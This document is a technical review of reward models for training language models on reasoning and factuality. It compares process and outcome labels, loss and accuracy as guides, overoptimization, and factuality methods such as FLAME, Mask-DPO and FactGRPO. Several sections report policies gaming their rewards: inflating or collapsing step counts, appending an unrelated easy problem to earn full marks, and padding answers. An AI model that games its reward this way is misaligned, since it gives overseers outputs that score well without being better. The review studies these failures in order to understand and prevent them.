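Outcome labels can reveal a bad step if the same kind of step appears in many solutions. Suppose a language model sometimes applies an invalid rule that always makes the final answer wrong, and that each of the other nine steps in a solution is correct 90 per cent of the time. Solutions without the rule then succeed 0.9⁹ = 39 per cent of the time. If the rule were harmless, the probability that seven solutions using it would all fail is only 0.61⁷ = 0.03, so seven such failures suggest that the rule is at fault.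 It therefore takes about seven outcome labels to learn what one step label shows, which is worthwhile when software provides outcome labels for free.

On harder problems, the number of failures needed rises steeply. If the other steps are correct only half the time, solutions without the rule succeed 0.2 per cent of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes about 1,750 failures. So outcome labels need not be much harder to learn from if the data contains enough successes. GSM8K met that condition far better than MATH, which fits the results of the two early studies.

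Some methods extract step scores from outcome labels explicitly. As *BioPRM* (2026) notes, this requires the reward to take a particular mathematical form. The usual choice is

score of a step = β × ln(P of step / P₀ of step)

where P is the step's probability under the model in training and P₀ its probability under the starting model. Training makes the total over all steps predict whether the final answer is correct, and the individual terms then serve as step scores. As with sentence scores learned from whole-answer preferences, though, nothing forces the low score onto the wrong step.

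In practice these scores locate mistakes poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models, both called EurusPRM, on ProcessBench, where the score combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. Both scored about 31, while a reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5. The EurusPRM models wrongly flagged errors in more than half of the flawless solutions to GSM8K problems. The temporally coherent reward model scored 44.9, so training on outcome labels can produce better results than EurusPRM's.

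### Which step labels work best

Zhang and colleagues also compared the three sources of step labels by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each. The last column gives the share of problems answered correctly, averaged over seven tests, when the reward model picked one of eight solutions.

| Step labels from | Solutions | ProcessBench | GSM8K part | Hardest part | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
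| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

The reward model trained on labels from sampled completions did best on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. On the hardest part, it approved only 54 per cent of the flawless solutions, while the models trained on the judge's labels and on human labels each approved at least 86 per cent. This would be expected if sampling labels many correct steps as wrong when the problem is hard. The judge and the sampling method labelled the same solutions, so the comparison between them is fair. The human labels covered different solutions and problems, so their lead is less certain.

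The last column reverses the order, though the differences there are small and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2 per cent. Judging the picked solutions by their final answers gives a reward model no credit for noticing that a right answer rests on wrong reasoning, and may count against it. One reward model trained on an older set of sampled labels found only 3.8 per cent of the mistakes in such solutions, while the one trained on human labels found 38.2 per cent. A developer who relied on the picking test could easily choose the reward model that is worse at checking steps.

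To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the judge and the sampling method agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40 per cent passed this filter, and a reward model trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model used this filter and scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge that helped label its data.

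They also tried graded labels, scoring each step by the share of its eight completions that succeeded. After filtering, yes/no labels were substantially better. Graded preference labels had helped because they were closer to the quantity the reward model had to learn. Here the grade measures the chance of eventual success, so a correct step in a hard problem gets a low grade.

### How policies exploit the steps

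A reward model's flaws are less likely to be exploited when it only picks solutions than when it is used to train a policy, because the policy can learn to find them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process reward models exploit the models' flaws without reasoning any better. One flaw is that the policy decides where its steps begin and end, so it can change its reward by dividing the same reasoning differently, much as a policy can add sentences when sentence scores are summed.

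Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a reward model that outputs a verdict with an explanation for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways of using these verdicts and measured average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1% |
| Final verdict plus separate rewards for steps | 41.2% |
| Final verdict, applied only to steps whose verdicts agree with it | 44.0% |
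| 0.6 × final verdict + 0.4 × share of correct steps | Lowest of the four |

The third method reinforces only the correct steps of a solution that passes and penalises only the wrong steps of one that fails. In the pen sum, it would not penalise the correct division in step 1. Its lead of about 3 points is uncertain, because two of the three tests have only 30 problems each.

The fourth reward led to what Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. A failed solution with one wrong step out of three earns 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27. If the policy splits the correct work into eleven trivial steps, it earns 0.4 × 11/12 = 0.37 with the same mistake. The policy's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 during training, with simple additions spread over several steps. The third method had the same problem unless the researchers penalised extra steps. The reward model found few mistakes in very long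 solutions, which left the method little to select.

Without a step penalty, the second method had the opposite effect, and the policy put its whole solution into one step. Each step's reward is +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and each token receives the rewards for its own step and all later ones. Before normalisation, tokens in the last step of a flawless ten-step solution therefore get only 0.1, while every token in a flawless one-step solution gets 1.

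Policies could also exploit coarse verdicts. Before Rahman and colleagues enforced a strict answer format, policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The reward model then gave full marks for that problem, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened with both outcome and process reward models.

The same experiments give a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of reward model in policy training. With only the final verdict as the reward, accuracy was 33.5 per cent with an outcome reward model, 34.0 per cent with a process reward model without explanations, and 41.1 per cent with one with explanations. Judging the steps added only 0.5 percentage points by itself, and most of the gain came from having the reward model reason about each step before judging it.

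### When the step markers disappear

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) scored solutions in parts, using the "###" markers that its policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tends to put before them. At least one marker appeared in 98.3 per cent of the policy's answers. At each marker, a judge compared the solution so far with a reference solution and scored it from 0 to 1. The policy's reward for a part was the change in that score. After training, many answers had only one part or no markers, which left little to score separately.

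Xiang and colleagues mainly blame the loss of the markers on a rule that gave zero reward to answers longer than 16,384 tokens. When they trained without the rule, the markers remained. But that run also used a different version of the model, so it doesn't show that the rule was the cause.

Their formula may have contributed. The first part has no earlier score to compare with, so its reward is its score minus the final one. If the scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the rewards are −0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. The more a solution improves, the larger the penalty on its first part, while a solution with only one part always gets 0. Xiang and colleagues tried other formulas and found similar accuracy, but they don't report how these affected the markers.

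Scoring each step was not clearly better than giving the whole solution one graded score. After a second round of training on final answers, the policy trained with step scores was ahead on one of four tests, with 63.4 per cent against 61.7, and behind on the other three by 1 to 2 points. Both policies beat one trained only on right-or-wrong rewards, so partial credit seems to have mattered more than the division into steps.

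### Cutting at points of uncertainty

One response is to stop using the policy's formatting to divide solutions into steps. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cuts each solution where the policy's entropy is highest, much as Yin and colleagues divided answers. It makes up to five cuts, at least ten tokens apart, so a solution has at most six segments. A process reward model scores each segment, and every token receives its segment's score plus an adjustment for whether the final answer is right. Because the number of cuts is capped, the policy gains nothing by writing more headings or splitting one addition into three steps.

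They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested it on 500 MATH problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (four worked examples in the prompt) | 49.8% |
| Final result only | 61.2% |
| Cuts at points of high entropy | 64.4% |
| Cuts at equal distances | 29.8% |
| Cuts at random points | 2.4% |

The gain over final results alone is 16 problems out of 500, and using a process reward model raised the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds. Cutting solutions in bad places left the policy worse than before training. Ding and colleagues suggest that arbitrary segments mix correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score wrongly rewards or punishes some of it. Unfamiliar input is another possible cause. The process reward model, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, learned from solutions divided at blank lines, so it may give unreliable scores when a segment ends in the middle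 of a calculation.

Instability may also explain part of the difference. A version that cut at high entropy but scaled the step scores differently reached 64.0 per cent, then fell to nearly zero in the sixth pass over the data. A larger policy trained only on step scores ended up writing short, meaningless strings. Ding and colleagues argue that early steps with below-average scores make the policy less likely to write anything that follows them, so it learns to stop early. They acknowledge that their proof is incomplete.

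Entropy cuts can leave segments long enough to hold several steps. In a 2,000-token solution, six segments average more than 300 tokens each. The policy also still influences where the cuts fall, because they depend on its uncertainty. Ding and colleagues did not test whether a policy can learn to exploit this.

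## Does a lower training loss mean more factual answers?

The reward model with the lowest loss may not produce the most factual policy, because four steps separate a low loss from factual answers, and each can fail. Developers would save a lot of work if the loss were a reliable guide, since it is easy to measure, whereas checking a policy's facts requires a trained policy and thousands of verdicts.

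| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Low training loss to low held-out loss | The reward model memorises its training answers |
| Low held-out loss to high preference accuracy | Loss also depends on the size of the score differences |
| High preference accuracy to a policy that improves | The policy writes answers unlike the test pairs, or their scores are too similar to learn from |
| High reward for the policy to factual answers | The policy exploits the reward model's errors, or the labels measure something other than facts |

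Most studies cover only one or two of these steps, and they usually measure the policy's quality with another reward model instead of checking facts.

### Why losses for different units cannot be ranked

In FoRAG's Chinese test, GPT-4 judged about 66 per cent of the starting model's answers and 93 per cent of its sentences to be factual. Suppose a reward model knows only these rates, so it outputs 0.658 for every answer or 0.935 for every sentence. Its average log loss is

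per answer: −(0.658 × ln 0.658 + 0.342 × ln 0.342) = 0.64

per sentence: −(0.935 × ln 0.935 + 0.065 × ln 0.065) = 0.24

The sentence loss is much lower, although neither version can tell a true statement from a false one. It is lower only because most sentences are true. Other ways of calculating the loss change the numbers again, here for answers of six sentences:

| Calculation | Whole answers | Sentences |
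|---|---|---|
| Log loss per item | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Log loss summed over the answer | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Squared error per item | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Squared error summed over the answer | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Summing makes the sentence version look worse than the whole-answer version, when it would otherwise look better. FoRAG's loss formulas combine these differences, so its six losses would not have been comparable even if Cai and colleagues had reported them.

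One remedy is to compare each loss with that of the best constant guess:

share of loss removed = 1 − loss / loss of the constant guess

A whole-answer model with a loss of 0.50 has a loss 22 per cent lower than guessing would give, and a sentence model with a loss of 0.20 has a loss 17 per cent lower. The whole-answer model has therefore improved more, although its loss is two and a half times as high. Noisy labels still distort the comparison. Two rounds of human annotation agreed on only 69.5 per cent of FoRAG's whole answers, so even an excellent reward model could not bring its loss on such labels close to 0.

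A better remedy is to score all the reward models on the same target, such as whether the whole answer is free of errors. For example, a sentence-level model might give three sentences probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 of being true. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is free of errors is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.513. If the answer does contain an error, the model's loss is −ln(1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.72, which can be compared directly with a whole-answer model's loss on the same answer.

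### Eight reward models on a common target

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of simulated preference labels, but calculated every model's loss against the same target, the exact preference probabilities for 1,024 held-out pairs.

| Training labels | Llama, loss | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, loss | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 0.5736 | 76.7% | 0.5709 | 82.4% |
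| Three grades | 0.5715 | 80.2% | 0.5704 | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 0.5714 | 81.0% | 0.5704 | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 0.5711 | 81.9% | 0.5698 | 87.0% |

Llama's loss fell by 0.0025 from the coarsest labels to the finest, while its RewardBench accuracy rose by more than five points. Across five runs with the same labels, the standard deviation was about 0.002 for loss and at most 0.34 points for accuracy, so the fall in loss could easily be chance, but the gain in accuracy could not.

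The loss moved so little partly because no reward model could have removed most of it. Liu and colleagues had softened the target probabilities to imitate how often people disagree, so many lay between 0.6 and 0.7. For a pair with a true preference of 0.65, a model that predicts exactly 0.65 has a loss of 0.647, and one that always guesses 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, a difference of less than 0.05. Accuracy on these held-out pairs also barely rose, unlike accuracy on RewardBench.

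Across the eight combinations, a lower average loss always went with higher RewardBench accuracy, even between Llama and Gemma. This is probably the best evidence for relying on loss, but it took five runs per combination. The eight averages span only 0.0038, less than twice the standard deviation of a single run, so someone who compared single runs of two combinations could easily pick the worse combination. Liu and colleagues also chose the learning rate and other settings based on the loss when the labels were exact probabilities, which may have slightly favoured the finer labels.

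When models are trained with different loss formulas, the one with the lower log loss can be less accurate. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama with hinge loss, which for a yes/no label is max(0, 2 − d), where d is the preferred answer's lead. This loss reaches 0 once the lead is 2, so it does not train the model to give accurate probabilities. The hinge version trained on exact probabilities had a log loss of 0.603 and a RewardBench accuracy of 78.0 per cent. The ordinary version trained on two grades had a lower log loss, 0.574, but a lower accuracy, 76.7 per cent.

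### A high loss with high accuracy

Loss can be far more misleading than this. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, loss | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, loss | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.042 | 76.6% | 6.476 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.333 | 76.7% | 0.603 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.419 | 75.5% | 0.578 | 82.8% |
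| 75% | 0.534 | 77.5% | 0.612 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.693 | 44.2% | 0.693 | 49.3% |

Gemma trained without ties had a loss of 6.476, more than nine times the loss from always making the same guess, yet it ranked 83.2 per cent of RewardBench pairs correctly. Gemma trained only on ties had a far lower loss but did no better than chance, so a developer who chose between the two by loss would have picked the worse reward model.

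The likely cause is overconfidence. Without ties, training on any label pushes two scores further apart. Suppose one answer in a pair has a 0.65 probability of being preferred, and the model scores it 18.5 points higher than the other. The expected loss is then about 0.35 × 18.5 = 6.5. Dividing all the model's scores by 30 would reduce the lead to 0.62 and the expected loss to 0.65 without changing how the model ranks any pair.

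Smaller differences in loss were also misleading. Gemma's loss was lower with half the pairs tied than with a quarter tied (0.578 against 0.603), but its RewardBench accuracy was also lower (82.8 against 84.9 per cent). The accuracy gap is only about twice the standard deviation of the quarter-tied runs, so it is weak evidence at best. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the half-tied version was slightly more accurate, so the lower loss went with higher accuracy on familiar questions but not on new ones.

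These losses should be compared only within a column. Llama's 0.333 is far below the 0.571 it reached in the first experiment after training on the exact probabilities, so the two experiments probably calculated the loss against different labels.

### Repeated passes over the data

A training loss, unlike the held-out losses above, also falls when a model sees the same pairs again. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether repeating the data helps. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger "gold" reward model, which also scored the results. Making four passes over the data instead of one did not change the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

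Extra passes can help, though. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models in a controlled set-up, and eight of the eighteen best had made two passes, although the usual practice is to stop after one. Training loss can fall whether or not an extra pass improves the model, so developers need held-out data to check.

### From accuracy to a better policy

Preference accuracy, an alternative to training loss, is a good guide when the reward model only picks answers. RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models can find the one correct answer among four, on subjects that include factuality, mathematics and safety. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then had each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two results was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions predicted the results best,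 although the correlation was weaker for PopQA, the benchmark of short factual questions.

Accuracy was much less informative when the researchers trained policies with PPO. They used 17 reward models to train a policy that initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about 60. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were based on a different version of Llama than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself.

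*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score does not always lead to a better policy. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept length much more stable.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the answers it is likely to write. They measure these differences by the reward variance:

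reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the ranking is.

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, using a stronger reward model as the ground truth. They also built a version of the ground truth that kept the same ranking of answers but put their scores closer together.

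| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, scores closer together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The last reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models improved it faster than the ground truth did. After one pass, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the reward that Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, and they note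 that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the true quality of policies trained on inaccurate rewards stops rising sooner and may fall.

Loss could sometimes reveal this problem when accuracy cannot. If a reward model barely separates the policy's answers, its Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of those answers will be close to 0.69, though its loss on other models' answers might be low.

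### Errors that do not matter, and some that help

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, but a wrong score hardly affects a policy if the policy almost never writes that answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors even speed up training. Suppose a policy often writes "The Eiffel Tower is tall", which is true but unhelpful, and rarely writes a complete and correct answer. If the reward model accurately gives the vague answer 0.8 and the complete one 1, training first makes the vague answer more common, because the policy writes it so often. The complete answer then becomes even rarer, and the policy can get stuck for a long time. Wrongly giving the vague answer −1 would avoid this, and in a simulation with these scores, the policy then moved straight to the best answer.

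Fine labels often give partial credit, which can affect what a policy learns. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting with a verb. In one version, each requirement was worth 0.5. In the other, the policy got 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one requirement was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. When they were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked. The experiment did not involve facts, but averaging claim labels over a sentence might similarly lead a policy to write sentences that are only mostly true.

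Shang and colleagues also used 13 reward models to train each of four policies and compared each reward model's accuracy with the true gain. They tried a corrected accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers still score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

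Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produce the best policies. They trained reward models on feedback that Wu and colleagues had collected, stopped the training at different points, and used the resulting models to train T5 policies. The factuality reward models had accuracies of 64 to 77 per cent, and one in the middle of that range produced the best policy.

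This is weak evidence that accuracy in a reward model does harm. Always answering "no error" is right for about 68 per cent of the sentences, and the least accurate reward models did worse than that. If ten reward models were equally useful and their policies differed only by chance, the most accurate one would produce the top-scoring policy only one time in ten. Another reward model scored the policies, and it was wrong about more than one sentence in five, so a higher-scoring policy was not necessarily more factual.

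A much larger study supports the same conclusion, though for creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy's rating peaked at 961 when the judge answered immediately and at 803 when it reasoned first. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the finished, more accurate one.

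The 32-billion-parameter judge also answered immediately and was trained by the same method as the other immediate-answer judges, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the study shows that the judge that imitates a reference most accurately on a fixed set of pairs does not always improve a policy the most, as measured by that same reference.

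### When reward rises and quality falls

A policy can also earn more and more reward while its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this by comparing the score from the reward model that trained the policy with the gold reward model's score. Their policies and reward models came from the GPT-3 family. With d as the square root of the drift from the starting model, the gold score followed

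picking the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score rises until d = 2.5, where it peaks at 1.25. This corresponds to picking the highest-scoring of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, the gold score falls while the score used to pick the answers keeps rising.

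The reward model did not change while the policy was trained, so its loss on held-out pairs was the same whether the policy was improving or getting worse. Loss on a fixed set of pairs therefore cannot show when to stop training the policy.

How far a policy can safely go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain is at most

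σ × √(2 × min(drift, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the logarithm is 7.6 for a thousand comparisons and 14.5 for a million. A thousand times as much data therefore roughly doubles the useful amount of drift and raises the maximum gain by only 38 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Those experiments selected or reweighted the starting model's answers, so reinforcement learning may behave somewhat differently.

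### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also rank answers correctly by using a feature that a policy can exploit. If corrected answers in the training data happen to be longer, the reward model can achieve a low loss by giving longer answers higher scores. It would rank most held-out pairs correctly, but the policy would learn to write longer answers instead of more factual ones.

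Conventional reward models output only a number, so their reasons can't be checked, but some reward models also explain their verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with human experts' reasons. In one example, people preferred the second of two sets of advertisements, partly because the first omitted the product's name and broke a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set. o3's explanation included three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini's included none and instead cited the emoji and layout. Over the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's agreement with human reasons was almost 50 per cent lower.

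*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Training with Qwen3-14B improved the policy, while training with RRM-32B made its performance collapse even though the reward kept rising. On one benchmark, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B only to match the labels raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched reasons to 46.9 per cent.

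Lai and colleagues report that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark. Counting only verdicts that were right for matching reasons raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. But these figures appear to rest on seven reward models. Recalculating from the published scores without one of them, RRM-32B, gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure still predicts policy quality better, but most of accuracy's apparent weakness as a predictor comes from RRM-32B. That model's failure was serious, however, and the accuracy scores did not reveal it.

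A written explanation may not describe what actually produced a verdict, so matching reasons don't prove sound judgement. Even so, policies scored about 2 points higher on average when their reward models had been rewarded for matching both labels and reasons, rather than labels alone.

### What loss is good for

Loss is most useful for finding runs that have failed. A Bradley–Terry loss that stays near 0.69 usually means that the reward model has learned almost nothing. This happened when all of Liu and colleagues' training pairs were ties. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, losses were close to this level whatever the model's size, and policies optimised against those models barely improved.

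A rising held-out loss can also be a sign of overfitting, but it may only mean that the model is becoming overconfident. Preference accuracy helps to tell the two apart, because overconfidence alone doesn't change the rankings. Developers can also rescale the scores to minimise the held-out loss before comparing models, as Gao and colleagues did. Rescaling would probably have removed most of the excess loss of the Gemma model trained without ties.

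Within one fixed set-up, held-out loss may also be informative about the policy. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one was larger and the other had more data. They found some support for this when picking the best of 1,000 answers, but called the evidence weak. All their reward models shared the same architecture, kind of label and source of preferences.

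Training loss cannot show whether whole-answer, sentence or claim labels lead to more factual answers, because changing the kind of label changes the training set-up. To compare them, developers have to train a policy with each kind of label and have people, or a judge that did not supply the labels, check the answers.

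## Comparing studies, and what a common test of factuality methods found

Comparing a policy trained on whole-answer labels with one trained on claim labels shows which labels work better only if everything else stays the same. Published studies rarely meet this condition, and they use such different models, datasets and measures that their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods and tested them under common conditions, and most of the published gains disappeared.

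### What has to be equal

The same reward can help one base model and do nothing for another. *Only Say What You Know* retrained four models with two rewards: VeriScore, which counts supported claims, and the yes/no reward for whole answers from Chen, Asai and colleagues. The table gives VeriScore results averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Yes/no reward |
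|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Results with the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Both rewards raised Llama's score by more than 6 points but barely changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen3 models. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same two Qwen3 models and found large gains, especially from the yes/no reward. The choice of measure does not explain the conflict, because the biographies their trained models wrote kept the correct claims and lost many wrong ones, which should have raised a VeriScore result too. The training prompts or the strength of the drift penalty may have differed.

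Studies can equalise the amount of labelling by number of verdicts, number of answers or the work involved. Suppose each answer has six sentences and 24 claims. Then 2,400 verdicts would cover 2,400 answers judged whole, 400 judged by sentence, or 100 judged by claim. If researchers label the same 100 answers in each way, the claim-trained model gets 24 times as many labels as the whole-answer model. Neither count measures how much work the labelling takes. A careful judge has to check most of an answer's claims before passing it as a whole, and Collins and colleagues found that finer feedback on images could take people over three times as long.

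The cleanest design is to check every claim once and build all three kinds of label from those verdicts. The models then learn from the same answers and the same judge, and only the unit each label covers differs. This would test whether the extra detail is useful. Testing whether it is worth the cost would require comparing the three kinds of label at equal cost.

Changing the judge that ranks the training answers can affect factuality scores more than changing the unit of feedback. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B twice with ordinary DPO, which learns from ranked pairs of answers. The trained model scored 56.8 per cent for factuality when FActScore ranked the answers and 68.4 per cent when a checker called ANAH-v2 ranked them. But ANAH-v2 also graded the test, and when FActScore graded it instead, the gap was only 0.8 points.

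Two judges may also be given different evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave the yes/no judge eight 512-token passages for a whole answer and the claim judge four 256-token passages for each claim. The yes/no check was two to four times as fast, so if both policies had been trained for the same amount of time, the one using the yes/no check would have trained on more answers.

Anyone comparing studies has to consider answer length and the test measure together. Precision favours short answers, while a measure that sets a target number of claims favours long ones, so a method that changes answer length can score better on one measure and worse on another.

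Some methods come close to having a setting that changes only granularity. In *Beyond Math and Code*, each token receives a reward for the whole answer plus a weight times the reward for its sentence. Setting the weight to zero gives every token in an answer the same credit, but it also discards the evidence behind the sentence rewards. Replacing each sentence's reward with the average sentence reward for the answer would keep that evidence and remove only the differences between sentences.

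### Methods that use different units

FLAME, FactAlign and Mask-DPO train the policy directly on labelled answers instead of on a reward model's scores, so they can show whether finer labels help, but not how finely a reward model should score answers.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, checked individual claims and used the results to rank whole answers. A language model picked out the instructions that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The policy wrote four answers to each instruction, software measured the share of correct claims in each answer, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares became a DPO pair. Lin and colleagues discarded pairs that differed too much in helpfulness and added other pairs ranked by helpfulness alone.

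With Llama 2 70B, 47.9 per cent of the claims in biographies were correct, compared with 42.3 per cent after standard training, and the answers were about as helpful. Most of this gain came from a change to the fine-tuning before DPO, rather than from ranking answers by their facts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on its own answers to factual questions instead of on human-written ones, which alone raised the figure to 46.3 per cent.

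Their reason was that a policy trained to state facts it does not know learns to make things up. In a pilot with Llama 2 7B, they used DPO to favour answers from a retrieval-augmented version of the model over the model's own. The favoured answers were more factual, but the share of correct claims in the trained model's answers fell from 39.1 to 23.5 per cent. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' method scored 77.5 per cent with answers sampled from the policy itself, 59.4 with answers from another model, and 39.4 when the policy could consult a reference document for the preferred answers only.

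Finer checking does not always help either. Sentences like "Of course" contain nothing to check, so Lin and colleagues tried leaving them out of the factuality score. The share of correct claims in biographies fell from 45.0 to 42.9 per cent, probably because the model that picked out the factual sentences made too many mistakes.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, combined labels for answers and sentences. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each text instead of a pair. An answer counted as good if its F1 score, which combines precision with a target of 100 supported claims, was above 0.75. A sentence counted as good only if all its claims were supported. The policy minimised

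answer loss + 2 × sentence loss

After one round of training Gemma 2B, F1 was 77.1 with the sentence loss and 73.1 without it, while precision was 78.4 per cent with it and 73.3 per cent without it. This is a fairly direct test of adding sentence labels, but removing the sentence loss also reduces the total weight on factuality. A fairer control would have given the answer-level factuality labels more weight.

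The headline result is less informative about accuracy, because longer answers can account for nearly all of the gain in F1. Three rounds of training raised F1 from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4 to 79.6 per cent, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. With precision unchanged, 135 claims would have included about 105 supported ones, enough for full recall and an F1 of about 87.

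Mask-DPO addresses a weakness of ranking whole answers. Suppose the Eiffel Tower answer, with two correct sentences out of three, is paired with an answer that has only one. Ordinary DPO makes every sentence of the better answer more probable, including the one that gives the height as 500 metres, and makes the correct sentence in the worse answer less probable. Gu and colleagues leave both out of the loss:

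−ln σ(β × [sum over correct sentences in preferred answer of ln(P / P₀) − sum over wrong sentences in rejected answer of ln(P / P₀)])

P and P₀ are again the probabilities under the policy and the starting model, here for a sentence. The mask raised the factuality score from 68.4 to 77.5 per cent when the test was scored with ANAH-v2, which had also supplied the training labels. Measured with FActScore, it rose only from 23.4 to 25.6. This is still one of the better comparisons of units, because both versions used the same base model and the same checker. Biographies also became shorter, and the number of wrong claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, while correct ones fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

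### Counting claims, and padding

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim counts as a reward during reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. If T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number that VeriScore finds supported, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × relevance

The first term is close to precision and the second rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the base model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

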